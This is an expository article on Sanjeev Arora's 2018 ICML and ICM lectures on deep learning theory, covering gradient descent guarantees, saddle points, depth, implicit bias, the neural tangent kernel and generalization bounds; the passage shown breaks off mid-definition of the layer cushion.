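# Sanjeev Arora's 2018 Lectures on Deep Learning Theory

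## The two lectures and the questions they asked

In July and August 2018, Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University gave two survey lectures on what mathematics could and could not yet explain about deep learning. In this branch of machine learning, a computer fits a neural network, a function built from many simple layers, to a large set of examples. Deep learning had dominated machine learning for about six years, but theory lagged well behind practice. Engineers could train a network with tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to label photographs correctly, but no mathematician could prove that it would do so.

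Arora became known for his work in computational complexity theory, the study of the resources needed to solve computational problems, and especially for his part in the PCP theorem. According to Princeton Engineering's *Sanjeev Arora elected to National Academy of Sciences* (2018), the theorem implies that any mathematical proof can be rewritten so that a few steps are enough to check it. He later turned to the theory of machine learning, and from 2017 he led a three-year program on it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

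### Stockholm and Rio de Janeiro

The first lecture was a tutorial, "Toward Theoretical Understanding of Deep Learning", at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm on 10 July 2018. ICML scheduled it for two and a quarter hours. The conference drew more than 5,000 people, and Pesah (2018) wrote in *Recent Advances for a Better Understanding of Deep Learning* that practitioners filled one of its biggest rooms to hear about theory. He linked their interest to a December 2017 talk in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems.

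Abel (2018), in *ICML 2018 Notes*, recorded five parts of Arora's ICML lecture. Arora began with optimization, asking why training succeeds when no general theorem guarantees that it will. He then asked why overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples, still predict well on new data. In the third part, he discussed what extra layers contribute. The fourth part covered unsupervised learning (learning without labels), especially generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces synthetic data and a second tries to tell it from real data.

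In the last part, Arora looked for simpler substitutes for deep learning. People find "A lion rules the jungle" and "The tiger hunts in the forest" similar, though they share no content words. The usual way to capture this similarity is to turn each sentence into a vector with a trained network. Arora suggested finding out what linear methods can do before committing to a deep model.

The second lecture was a plenary at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Rio de Janeiro on 7 August 2018. *The Mathematics of Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Arora, 2018), his web page for the plenary, describes the Stockholm tutorial as "geared toward a machine learning audience"; in Rio he had to introduce the subject itself. According to the International Mathematical Union's *Arora* (2018), he told the congress that deep learning was almost where physics had been in Newton's lifetime, when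 people had long accepted that things fall but had not asked why. He also warned against expecting machines to learn as people do, noting that early builders of flying machines had copied the flapping of birds' wings and failed.

The accompanying fourteen-page article in the congress proceedings, "Mathematics of Machine Learning: An Introduction", is more elementary than the Stockholm tutorial and reached the editors five months before it, in February 2018. Arora (2018) wrote in the article that "composing good music and proving math theorems" seemed out of reach for current machine learning paradigms. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a proof by one of its general-purpose reasoning models that settled a question Paul Erdős had raised in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows barely faster than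 n. The model disproved this by finding, for infinitely many n, arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Outside mathematicians checked the argument. Arora had limited his remark to "current" paradigms, so the proof shows how far the methods have advanced since 2018, not that he misjudged them at the time.

### The film-review model

The article's running example is a program that reads a film review and predicts the score, between 0 and 1, that the reviewer gave. The program starts with N reviews whose scores are known. Arora turned each review into a vector x whose coordinates count how many times each vocabulary word occurs. If the vocabulary has V = 100,000 words, nearly all the coordinates for a short review are zero.

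The simplest model is linear. Each word has a weight, and the predicted score is the sum of the weights of all the words in the review. If "enjoyable" had weight 0.2 and occurred twice, it would add 0.4. With θ for the vector of all the weights, the prediction is the dot product θ · x. To train the model is to choose the θ that minimizes the squared loss

Σᵢ (θ · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the true score of review i. After training, words like "terrific" should have high weights and words like "terrible" low or negative ones.

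Gradient descent is one way to find the minimum. The gradient ∇g(θ) of a loss g points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇g(θ), where the learning rate η controls the step size. This works for the film-review model because the squared loss of a linear model is convex. It is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where the algorithm could stop too early.

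The program's purpose is to score reviews it has never seen, so a low loss on the training reviews is not enough. In his Rio lecture, Arora described the usual check, which is to fit the model on about 80% of the data and measure its error on the remaining 20%, according to *Machine learning can reveal the workings of the mind* (2018), a report by IMPA, the congress's host institute. If this test error is close to the training error, the model generalizes.

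There is good reason to worry that it will not. Suppose the program has only 10,000 reviews for its 100,000 weights. By elementary linear algebra, some θ then fits every training score exactly, whatever the scores are. Similarly, a curve of degree 20 can always pass through ten points, but one would not trust it away from those points. In practice, adding a term to the loss fixes the problem. Arora used λ‖θ‖², which penalizes large weights, and chose the multiplier λ by experiment.

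He then sketched why the penalty helps, assuming that all reviews are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For a single θ picked before anyone looks at the data, the average over a large sample is close to the average over the whole distribution. But training picks θ by looking at the sample, so this argument does not apply directly. A "union bound" solves the problem by showing that, with high probability, the two averages are close for every vector that training might have picked. This requires counting those vectors. If each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of a small number ε, a vector of small length has at most m = ‖θ‖²/ε² nonzero entries, which leaves at most (V choose m) · (1/ε)^m candidates. The number of reviews needed grows only with the logarithm of that count, so for a fixed accuracy it is roughly proportional to ‖θ‖² log V, which is usually far smaller than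 V. Ten thousand reviews can therefore be enough for a hundred thousand weights if the weights are small.

Arora acknowledged that the weak point was the assumption of a fixed distribution, since last year's reviews surely differ from this year's. He set the difficulty aside, as most theorists do.

### From word weights to deep nets

The linear model ignores word order, so "Good, is it not?" gets the same score as "It is not good." A better program would have to use phrases and sentences. Researchers could design such features by hand, but Arora reported that the best results came from having the machine learn them, and that a deep net was the most powerful way to do this.

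A deep net alternates two operations: multiplication by a matrix, and a simple nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. Starting from the input z₀ = x, a net with d layers computes

zᵢ = σ(Aᵢ zᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, d

and its output is z_d. The most popular choice of σ in 2018 was the rectified linear unit, σ(z) = max{0, z − b}, which replaces every value below the threshold b by zero and subtracts b from the rest. The entries of the matrices Aᵢ and the thresholds are the parameters. Without σ the whole net would collapse into a single matrix, since a product of matrices is a matrix, and it could compute nothing that a linear model cannot.

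Training works as before, by gradient descent on a loss. Computing the gradient by naively applying the chain rule would take a number of operations that grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is infeasible with tens of millions of parameters. Backpropagation computes the same gradient in a number of operations proportional to the number of parameters.

Neither guarantee from the film-review example holds for deep nets. Their loss is nonconvex, so gradient descent may stop at a point far from the best. Today's nets also often have many more parameters than training examples, and there is no accepted argument like the one about small weights to explain why they generalize. In practice, the trained nets are good and do generalize. Arora listed explaining these two facts as open problems.

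### What theory was for, and what stood in its way

Deep learning had plenty of intuitions, many of them in conflict. In Stockholm, Arora said he wanted a theory to provide "theorems that sort through competing intuitions" and lead to new concepts, according to Abel's notes. This is a more modest aim than a full proof that a given network will work. It also gives a way to judge the results of the following years, since a theorem about an artificial case can be useful if it rules out a popular explanation.

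He also named an obstacle, which is that a theorem needs hypotheses, and the natural hypothesis would describe how inputs relate to labels. For a photograph x and the label y = "dog", nobody has such a description. No formula or short list of properties separates the arrays of pixels that show dogs from the ones that do not. In *Establishing a Theoretical Understanding of Machine Learning*, an article on the Institute for Advanced Study's program, Arora asked, "What makes a bunch of pixels a picture of a pedestrian?" The same problem arises with film reviews, because there is no mathematical model of English either.

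The shape of the loss function depends on the data, so it is unknown too. Arora therefore treated the function as a black box. An algorithm can submit parameters θ and get back the loss and its gradient there, and the theorist may assume little else. With such limited access, no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best parameters, because a space of d dimensions contains exponentially many directions, every two of them more than 60 degrees apart, which is too many to try. Theorists can instead assume some structure in the network or the data, which allows stronger theorems about cases further from practice.

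### The closing advice

Arora ended the tutorial with suggestions for what to work on. He suggested borrowing from physics and the theory of differential equations, in particular the calculus of variations, which deals with whole paths rather than single points. He also suggested unsupervised learning. He granted that everything in it was new and NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case), but thought the field would grow by facing this. He wanted models of how a machine might learn language or skills through interaction, where he found both theorists and practitioners short of basic ideas. Although his own field, complexity theory, is done with pencil and paper, he thought the best theory of deep learning would come from working with real data and training real networks, since nonconvexity seemed to make "armchair theory less fruitful".

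Reinforcement learning was on the list too, and there he saw very little theory at all. The term covers agents that take long sequences of actions, such as a self-driving car or a program that plays Go. In the congress article Arora used the standard formulation, a Markov decision process. An agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s, a, s′), and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π assigns an action to every state. The best policy maximizes the expected value of

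Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁)

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum finite. If the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming finds the best policy efficiently. But the state of a car is a vector of speeds, directions and distances, and for such problems the task is NP-hard. Practitioners rely on heuristics, often with a deep net to represent the policy, and the agent usually has to learn the transition probabilities along the way.

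Even the meaning of generalization was unclear here. For film reviews it was exact, because the training and test reviews were independent draws from the same distribution. Theorists of ordinary deep nets could therefore define the gap between training and test error, even though they could not explain it. An agent, however, gathers its data by acting, so each improvement in its policy changes the situations from which it learns next. For example, a car that has learned to stay in its lane no longer collects data from the edge of the road. Because the draws are not independent and the distribution changes, there is no obvious counterpart to the held-out 20% of reviews. Arora wrote that a start would be to formalize what it means for training to generalize in this setting.

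### Courses and a special year

In September 2018, Arora repeated the two subjects for mathematicians on successive days of Harvard University's *Ahlfors Lecture series* (2018). The day after the second lecture, he began a graduate course at Princeton. The schedule of Princeton University's *Computer Science 597G* (2018) follows the tutorial closely, from saddle points through generalization to GANs and sentence vectors, but it also includes a proof that gradient descent can bring the training error of some simple overparameterized nets to zero. In *Theoretical Deep Learning*, Arora (2019) set out the next year's course, with a whole lecture on the neural tangent kernel, which the 2018 schedule does not mention. This kernel is a fixed measure of similarity between inputs that describes training in one limit of infinitely wide networks.

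Arora also led a larger venture, a special year on optimization, statistics and theoretical machine learning at the Institute for Advanced Study in 2019–20. He was already recruiting for it when he spoke in Rio, so it did not result from the lectures, but it had a similar purpose. Eighteen members came each term to study how those older disciplines were changing in response to deep learning, according to the Institute's *Special Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning*. They also helped draft an e-book on deep learning theory.

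In October 2019, theorists and practitioners met for four days at "Theory of Deep Learning: Where next?", the special year's main workshop on the subject. The program for the Institute for Advanced Study's *Workshop on Theory of Deep Learning* (2019) lists Arora's talk as "Is optimization the right language to understand deep learning?", a question about the framing he had opened with in Stockholm. Chi Jin and Sham Kakade spoke on reinforcement learning, and a separate workshop on reinforcement learning and control followed in November.

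It is hard to tell how much of this reached practitioners. Some members met Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known builders of neural networks, at a workshop in Barbados in February 2020. The Institute for Advanced Study reported that LeCun had already used one of the new theoretical ideas in a paper, but it cited a personal communication and did not name the idea or the paper.

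## Why training succeeds and what depth adds

In the Stockholm tutorial, Arora set out three possible goals for a theory of training, which Abel recorded from easiest to hardest: showing that training reaches a critical point, a local minimum, or a global minimum. At a critical point, the gradient is zero. At a local minimum, no small change to the parameters lowers the loss, so the surface cannot curve downward in any direction. A global minimum is the lowest point anywhere. Theorems also differ in whether they apply to training from any starting point, a random one, or a carefully chosen one.

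### The basic guarantee

Gradient descent can always find a critical point if the loss does not bend too sharply. Suppose that its curvature is at most β in every direction. Then a step from θ to θ − η∇f changes the loss f by at most

−η‖∇f‖² + (β/2)η²‖∇f‖²

The first term is the drop expected from the slope alone, and the second is the most that curvature can cancel. With η = 1/β, the total is −‖∇f‖²/(2β). (Abel's notes give the step size as 1/(2β), which does not match the algebra below it.) While the gradient is longer than ε, each step therefore lowers the loss by at least ε²/(2β). If the loss starts at L and cannot fall below zero, there can be at most 2βL/ε² such steps. Gradient descent therefore reaches a gradient of length ε within a number of steps proportional to β/ε², however many parameters there are.

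The same formula guarantees a drop only if the step size η is below 2/β. On the one-dimensional bowl f(x) = (β/2)x², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηβ. If β = 10, a step size of 0.1 reaches the bottom in one step. A step size of 0.21 multiplies x by −1.1, so x changes sign and moves further from the bottom with every step.

### Saddle points and matrix completion

A critical point may be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The function x² − y² has one at the origin. If gradient descent starts on the line y = 0, it converges to the saddle. If it starts at y = 0.001 with learning rate η, each step multiplies y by 1 + 2η, so it eventually escapes. Deep nets have many saddles, partly because of symmetry. Swapping two hidden nodes along with their weights doesn't change the function the net computes, so each good solution has many copies, with saddles between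 them.

A small random push is enough to start the escape. In *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015), Ge and colleagues added noise to every step so that the parameters move a little in all directions. Their theorem covers "strict saddle" functions, where every saddle has a direction of clearly negative curvature. For these functions, about 1/η² steps bring the parameters, with high probability, to within roughly √η of a local minimum, up to factors that depend on the problem. According to Vodrahalli's notes on an earlier version of the talk, *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2018), Arora said the method's inventors did not recommend adding noise. Practitioners already use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the training data, and many researchers think this supplies enough noise.

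A local minimum may still be a poor solution, but theorists can rule this out for some problems. One such problem is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as the ratings that users would give to films they have not seen. This is possible only if the table has structure. Theorists usually assume that it has low rank, which means that every row is a combination of a few basic patterns. For example, if a table of rank one has rows (1, 2) and (3, ?), the missing entry must be 6, because the second row is a multiple of the first. One can write an n × n table of rank r as M = UVᵀ, where U and V have r columns each, and fit U and V to the known entries by gradient descent.

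Matrix completion amounts to training a two-layer linear net in which the input picks out a row and the training data give the output at one column. The loss is nonconvex, but Arora cited a recent proof that all its local minima are global. Its saddles are also strict, so noisy gradient descent can solve the problem from any starting point. However, the proof depends on knowing how the data were generated. Theorists had similar results for several other problems. According to Vodrahalli's notes, they all assumed a model of the data, which doesn't exist for photographs, and then showed that each step points at least partly toward the true solution.

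### Wider networks are easier to train

A larger hidden layer can make a net much easier to train, and this observation about real training seemed to need no model of the data. In what Arora called a folklore experiment, a net with one hidden layer of n nodes and random weights generates labels for random inputs. Some net with n hidden nodes therefore fits these labels perfectly, but gradient descent struggles to find one. Training becomes much easier if the new net has a larger hidden layer. Arora said that no theorem explained this.

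He took it from Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks*, who did have an argument for the extreme case. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least as many nodes as there are training examples. With random weights below it, the vectors this layer computes for the examples will normally be linearly independent. One can then freeze the lower layers and train only the output layer, which is a convex problem whose solution fits any labels. Livni and colleagues conceded that nets of this size "will overfit in any reasonable scenario", but suggested that training might get steadily easier as nets grow toward that size. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) found more evidence for this intuition and called it difficult to formalize.

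In the same work, Livni and colleagues also review a proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn from all data labeled by small two-layer nets, even if it may use a larger net. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the proof concerns the worst possible data. Arora wrote in the congress article that real problems are better behaved, but he could not say how.

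### What depth can express

The usual argument for depth is that deep nets can express more. A net with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function but may need an enormous number of nodes. Arora cited two separation theorems from 2016, by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir and by Matus Telgarsky. Telgarsky used a sawtooth function, made by repeatedly applying a tent-shaped function to its own output. The tent rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and a layer of two rectified linear units can compute it. Each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces, so k layers with two nodes each produce 2^k pieces. A net with one hidden layer of N nodes has at most N + 1 pieces. With k = 20, the deep net needs 40 nodes and the shallow one more than a million. Eldan and Shamir used a function that depends only on the distance from the origin. Two hidden layers of moderate size can approximate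 it, but one hidden layer needs a width exponential in the dimension.

Nobody needs to learn either function in practice. Arora wanted a natural learning problem that nets of some depth cannot solve but slightly deeper nets can. He thought this was out of reach, again because there was no mathematical description of natural data.

### Depth as acceleration

Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, found that depth can sometimes speed up training. To separate the speedup from expressive power, they studied linear nets, where extra layers add no new functions. Most researchers had believed that depth made training harder, because the gradient fades as it passes back through many layers.

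In the simplest case, a linear model has a weight vector w and a convex loss with gradient g. Replace w with the product w₁w₂, where w₁ is a vector and w₂ a single number. The model can still represent exactly the same predictions, but the loss is now nonconvex. By the chain rule, the gradient is w₂g for w₁ and w₁ · g for w₂. With very small steps, training approaches a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which

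dw₁/dt = −w₂g and dw₂/dt = −(w₁ · g)

so the product moves according to

dw/dt = −w₂²g − (w₁ · g)w₁

Suppose that training starts from a balanced point, where w₂² = ‖w₁‖². Both sides change at the same rate, −2w₂(w₁ · g), so they stay equal. It follows that ‖w‖ = w₂², and the equation becomes

dw/dt = −‖w‖(g + the projection of g on w)

An ordinary linear model would follow dw/dt = −g. The extra number makes w move faster when w is long, and doubles the part of the motion that lies along w. For example, if g = (1, 1), the ordinary model moves with velocity (−1, −1) wherever w is. With the extra number, the velocity is (−6, −3) at w = (3, 0) but only (−0.2, −0.1) at w = (0.1, 0). If training starts near zero, w is roughly the distance and direction moved so far. The method therefore speeds up along the path already taken, much like momentum, a standard way to accelerate gradient descent.

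The extra number helps with some losses. Suppose two weights a and b have the loss (a − 10)⁴/4 + (b − 1)⁴/4 and start near zero. Ordinary gradient descent diverges unless η is below 0.02, because the slope in a is steep at first. That limit slows learning of b, since with η = 0.002 a step removes only 0.2% of an error of 1 in b. With the extra number, ‖w‖ is about 10 once a has nearly reached its target, so the same η removes about 2%. But the extra number also lowers the largest safe η, so a fair comparison requires tuning η separately for each model.

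Arora and colleagues compared an ordinary linear model with nets of two and three layers on 2,565 gas-sensor readings, each with 128 features. With a fourth-power loss, the nets trained much faster than the linear model. With the squared loss, they trained slightly slower, which agrees with earlier work. The curvature of a squared loss stays the same however large the error is, so one distant target does not require small steps for the other weights.

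On the fourth-power loss, plain gradient descent on three layers was faster than AdaGrad and AdaDelta, two methods designed to speed up training. It was clearly slower than Adam, a popular optimizer that combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter, but adding layers made Adam faster too. More depth can also stall training. With weights starting near zero, a four-layer net made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer net was still stuck after 100,000. Starting each layer near the identity matrix removed the problem.

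They also proved that, for more than two layers, no penalty term added to the original loss can produce the same motion. In a small nonlinear network for recognizing handwritten digits, replacing each matrix in the fully connected layers with a product of two made training considerably faster, though it added about 15% more parameters. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents this replacement as a practical technique.

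### The trajectory

In 2018 Arora treated the speed of training and the quality of the result as mostly separate subjects, but by 2019 he doubted that they could be separated. In a workshop talk that year, *Is Optimization a sufficient language to understand Deep Learning?*, he argued that important things happen along the path of gradient descent that the value of the loss does not fully capture. An overparameterized net has many solutions with almost zero loss, only some of which predict well on new data, and the loss cannot distinguish them. The training method determines which solution the net reaches, so a faster method may reach a worse one.

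Suppose a linear model has two weights, u and v, and one training example, which it fits exactly when u + v = 2. The solutions include (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3), all with zero loss. The gradient always points along (1, 1), so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the shortest solution, even though the loss has no penalty on length. From (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). This implicit bias depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm. Arora credited the idea to earlier work by Behnam Neyshabur, Suriya Gunasekar and others.

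Arora's richer example was matrix completion, the problem of filling in a table's missing entries. The classical method looks for a table that fits the known entries and has a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. These values measure how strongly each basic pattern contributes to the table, so a small norm favors low rank. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues dropped the nuclear norm penalty. They used full-sized matrices U and V, whose product can represent any table, and trained from a small random start. Gradient descent still recovered the missing entries about as well as the classical method, and they conjectured that it was implicitly minimizing the nuclear norm.

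Arora, Nadav Cohen, Wei Hu and Yuping Luo then tried products of three and four matrices, which they called deep matrix factorization. According to Arora's *Opening the black box* slides, they tested it on 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5. With 5,000 known entries, every depth worked well. With 2,000, depths three and four had far smaller errors than depth two and beat nuclear norm minimization. Adam lowered the loss faster than gradient descent in this problem, but predicted the missing entries slightly worse.

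Their explanation extends the equation for acceleration. In a product of N matrices, a singular value σ changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2−2/N) times the pull of the gradient on its pattern. Under equal pull, singular values of 1 and 0.01 change equally fast with one matrix. With two matrices, the larger changes 100 times as fast as the smaller, and with three, about 460 times as fast. A few patterns therefore grow early and fit the data while the rest stay near zero, so the resulting table is close to low rank.

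Arora and his coauthors suspected that no norm could describe this bias, but their experiments did not prove it. In 2020 Noam Razin and Cohen proved it for a 2 × 2 table whose upper left entry, x, is missing. The lower right entry is 0 and the other two are 1. Minimizing any norm would keep x finite. But if the matrices start balanced and their product has a positive determinant, the determinant stays positive during training, so x times the lower right entry must exceed the product of the other two. As training fits the known entries, the other two approach 1 and the lower right entry shrinks to 0, so x must grow without limit. Every norm of the table then goes to infinity, while the table gets closer to rank one relative to its size. This rules out norms as a general explanation, although a bias toward low rank still fits the example.

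### Infinitely wide networks

The 2019 talk also covered nets of infinite width, where theorists can prove that training reaches a global minimum. The key is that in a very wide net with the usual random start, no single weight has to change much for the output to change a lot. Let f(x; θ) be the output for input x, and θ₀ the starting parameters. Over such small changes, f is almost linear in θ, and training depends on the inputs only through

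K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

where the gradients are with respect to the parameters. Arthur Jacot and colleagues named this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) in 2018. Two inputs are similar under it if the same changes to the weights affect both outputs. In the infinite limit K does not change during training. For the squared loss and gradient flow, the vector e of training errors then follows de/dt = −Ke, where the matrix K holds the kernel's values for all pairs of training examples. If its eigenvalues are all positive, every component of the error shrinks exponentially and the loss goes to zero, even though it is nonconvex in the weights.

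Nobody can train an infinite net directly, but Arora and five coauthors found an efficient way to compute the exact NTK for convolutional nets, which reuse the same small filters across an image. Their infinite net correctly labeled 77.4% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. No earlier kernel had done as well without being fitted to images, but the finite version of the net reached about 83%. Arora reported that a later, improved kernel got 89%. On 90 small classic datasets, the NTK averaged 81.95%, ahead of both random forests (81.56%) and trained finite nets (about 81%). The NTK was therefore a good learning method in itself, but the gap on CIFAR-10 suggested that finite nets do something the infinite limit leaves out.

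Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues argued in 2019 that the limit omits feature learning. In what they called "lazy" training, the weights barely move, so the hidden layers compute almost the same things after training as before. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reproduced one of Chizat and colleagues' experiments, in which a net with 200 hidden nodes learns to imitate a net with three. Multiplying the larger net's output by 0.1 made its weights grow and cluster around the directions that the smaller net used. Multiplying it by 30 left the weights almost where they started, though the loss still fell.

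This objection applies to the NTK limit, which scales the final layer by one over the square root of the width. Scaling it by one over the width instead makes the weights move further to produce the same output, and the hidden layers change even at infinite width. Several groups showed this for nets with one hidden layer in 2018, and Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to deeper nets in 2021. With their scaling, the best learning rate stays nearly constant as nets get wider, so engineers can tune it on a small model and use it on a large one. But the equations for these limits are much harder to solve, and the simple proof that the loss reaches zero no longer applies.

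### Training at the edge of stability

Actual training also breaks the condition behind the basic guarantee. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The guarantee requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η, where η is the step size, but it rose to about 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. With a step size of 0.01, it would settle near 200. If the loss were a simple bowl, sharpness above 2/η would make the parameters oscillate ever more widely, but in these networks the loss kept falling over the long run. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

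Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why training does not diverge. A toy loss, sx²/2, shows the mechanism, where s is a positive parameter and also the curvature in the direction of x. Once s exceeds 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. The slope of the loss in s is x²/2, so larger oscillations reduce s faster, until it falls below 2/η and the oscillations die out. In a real network, other effects keep raising the sharpness, and the opposing effects balance near 2/η.

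In 2025 Cohen and colleagues modeled the whole training path. In their model, the parameters, averaged over the oscillations, follow gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature, whose strength depends partly on the step size. The predictions closely match full-batch training of realistic networks but do not yet cover stochastic gradient descent in general. No one can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks, and researchers also don't know why lower curvature sometimes goes with better predictions on new data.

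### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues consider results like these the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they call "learning mechanics". Like Arora in 2019, they focus on the training process, reasoning that neither an implicit bias toward simple functions nor the ease of training oversized nets can be explained without working out what training does. They want quantitative predictions about average behavior that experiments can refute, rather than the worst-case guarantees of classical optimization. Researchers can test such predictions well because they know the exact equations of training and can record every weight and gradient. The main difficulty is still the data, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems.

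They concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that engineers found most training methods by trial and error. One of the few exceptions they can cite is the transfer of learning rates from small models to large ones. They also say it is unexplained why Adam and a newer optimizer, Muon, consistently train large language models better than stochastic gradient descent.

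## Why oversized networks predict well on new data

An implicit bias explains why training picks one solution among many, but it does not guarantee that the solution works on new data. Learning theorists usually get this guarantee by counting the models that training could have produced. Arora gives a simple example of this count for the film-review model, with its 100,000 word weights and 10,000 reviews.

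### Counting models with small weights

For one fixed weight vector, the chance that its average error on N reviews differs from its true average by more than ε is at most about e^(−ε²N). The count uses a union bound, which multiplies this by T, the number of weight vectors that training might pick, so N must be somewhat larger than (log T)/ε² to keep the total small.

Arora kept T small by rounding the weights to multiples of ε. If a review's coordinates are word frequencies that add up to 1, rounding changes its predicted score by at most ε/2. At most ‖θ‖²/ε² weights stay nonzero, so log T is roughly ‖θ‖² log V/ε². Doubling the vocabulary size V from 100,000 to 200,000 words raises log V only from 11.5 to 12.2.

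Arora's article gives the number of reviews needed as roughly ‖θ‖² log V/ε², but its printed steps lead to a larger number. The expression for log T already has ε² in its denominator, and dividing by ε² again gives ‖θ‖² log V/ε⁴. With ‖θ‖² = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is about a million reviews instead of 11,500.

The stated rate is still correct. The extra factor appears because the argument uses one number, ε, for both the rounding error and the gap between training and test error. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) separates the two for linear classifiers. Suppose θ has length 1 and every training example clears the decision boundary by a margin γ. The rounding error can then be as large as γ, and a gap of ε requires about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, up to logarithms. Rescaling θ so that the margin is 1 changes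 this to ‖θ‖²/ε².

### The general bound

The same reasoning gives a bound for any class of models:

test loss − training loss ≤ roughly √(C/N)

The capacity C is roughly the logarithm of the number of distinct models. The simplest estimate of C is the number of parameters. A more refined estimate is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way.

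Arora's usual example was VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, trained on the 50,000 labeled photographs of CIFAR-10. Vodrahalli recorded its size as more than 6 million parameters and Abel as 20 million. The layer sizes that Arora and colleagues list fit the standard layout, which has about 20.5 million. This makes the bound √(20,500,000/50,000), or about 20. The loss here is the fraction of wrong labels, which can't exceed 1, so a bound of 20 gives no information, or is "vacuous" in theorists' terms. The network labeled all the training photographs correctly and 92.45% of the held-out ones, so the actual gap was less than 0.08. Guaranteeing even a gap of 0.1 with this bound would take about two billion training photographs.

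### Networks that fit random labels

The parameter count may greatly overstate what these networks can represent, and a better measure of capacity might be small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million parameters, fit every training label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among the ten classes. Trained the same way on the true labels, it again fit every training label but classified 85.75% of the test photographs correctly. A larger version fit 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

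*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the networks that training can reach do not form a simple class. If they did, training error would have to be close to test error. Random labels make test error high, so training error would be high too, but it was almost zero.

This rules out the VC dimension as an explanation. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels of +1 and −1 and is close to its maximum of 1 for these networks. Uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example is replaced, fails because it does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value for the network that generalizes and the one that does not.

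A penalty on large weights explains why the film-review model predicts well on new data, but not why these networks do. Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with such a penalty and randomly cropped training images, and still 85.75% without either. A network also doesn't need to be especially large to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues constructed a two-layer net with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, which is about 103,000 parameters for CIFAR-10.

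Training on real photographs might still select simple networks from a very rich class. So theorists looked for a property that trained networks have but most networks in their class lack.

### Flat minima and PAC-Bayes bounds

One old candidate explanation is flatness. At a flat minimum, the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. If a weight can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.4 without raising the loss much, one digit is enough to record it. The whole network then has a short description, and few networks have short descriptions.

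PAC-Bayes bounds make this idea quantitative. The theorist fixes a probability distribution P over parameters before seeing the data and chooses another, Q, after training. The capacity is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far the data moved the distribution. Suppose that both are Gaussian with standard deviation s, and that P is centered on the starting parameters θ₀ and Q on the trained parameters θ. The divergence is

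‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2s²)

A network that tolerates more noise allows a larger s and so has a smaller capacity. But the bound applies to networks drawn from Q, which are noisy versions of the trained network.

Flatness also depends on which weights represent the function. In a net of rectified linear units, multiplying one layer's weights and thresholds by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but makes the loss much more sensitive to some weights. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, by searching for the distribution Q that gave the best bound. Arora and colleagues found this "very creative" but thought it gave little insight into which properties of networks help them predict well on new data.

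### Noise stability and compression

Arora, Rong Ge, Behnam Neyshabur and Yi Zhang studied noise in the signals between layers instead of in the parameters. They added random noise to the input of one layer of a trained VGG-19. The noise vector was 10% as long as the input vector, and the relative error shrank rapidly as it passed through the higher layers.

A single matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix A stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves lengths in the 99 perpendicular directions unchanged. An input along the first direction becomes 10 times longer. Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, so it becomes only about 1.4 times longer. Noise that starts at 10% of the signal's length therefore shrinks to about 1.4% of it.

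The *layer cushion* measures this effect. For layer i, with matrix Aᵢ and input z, it is the largest number μᵢ such that

μᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F ‖z‖ ≤ ‖Aᵢz‖
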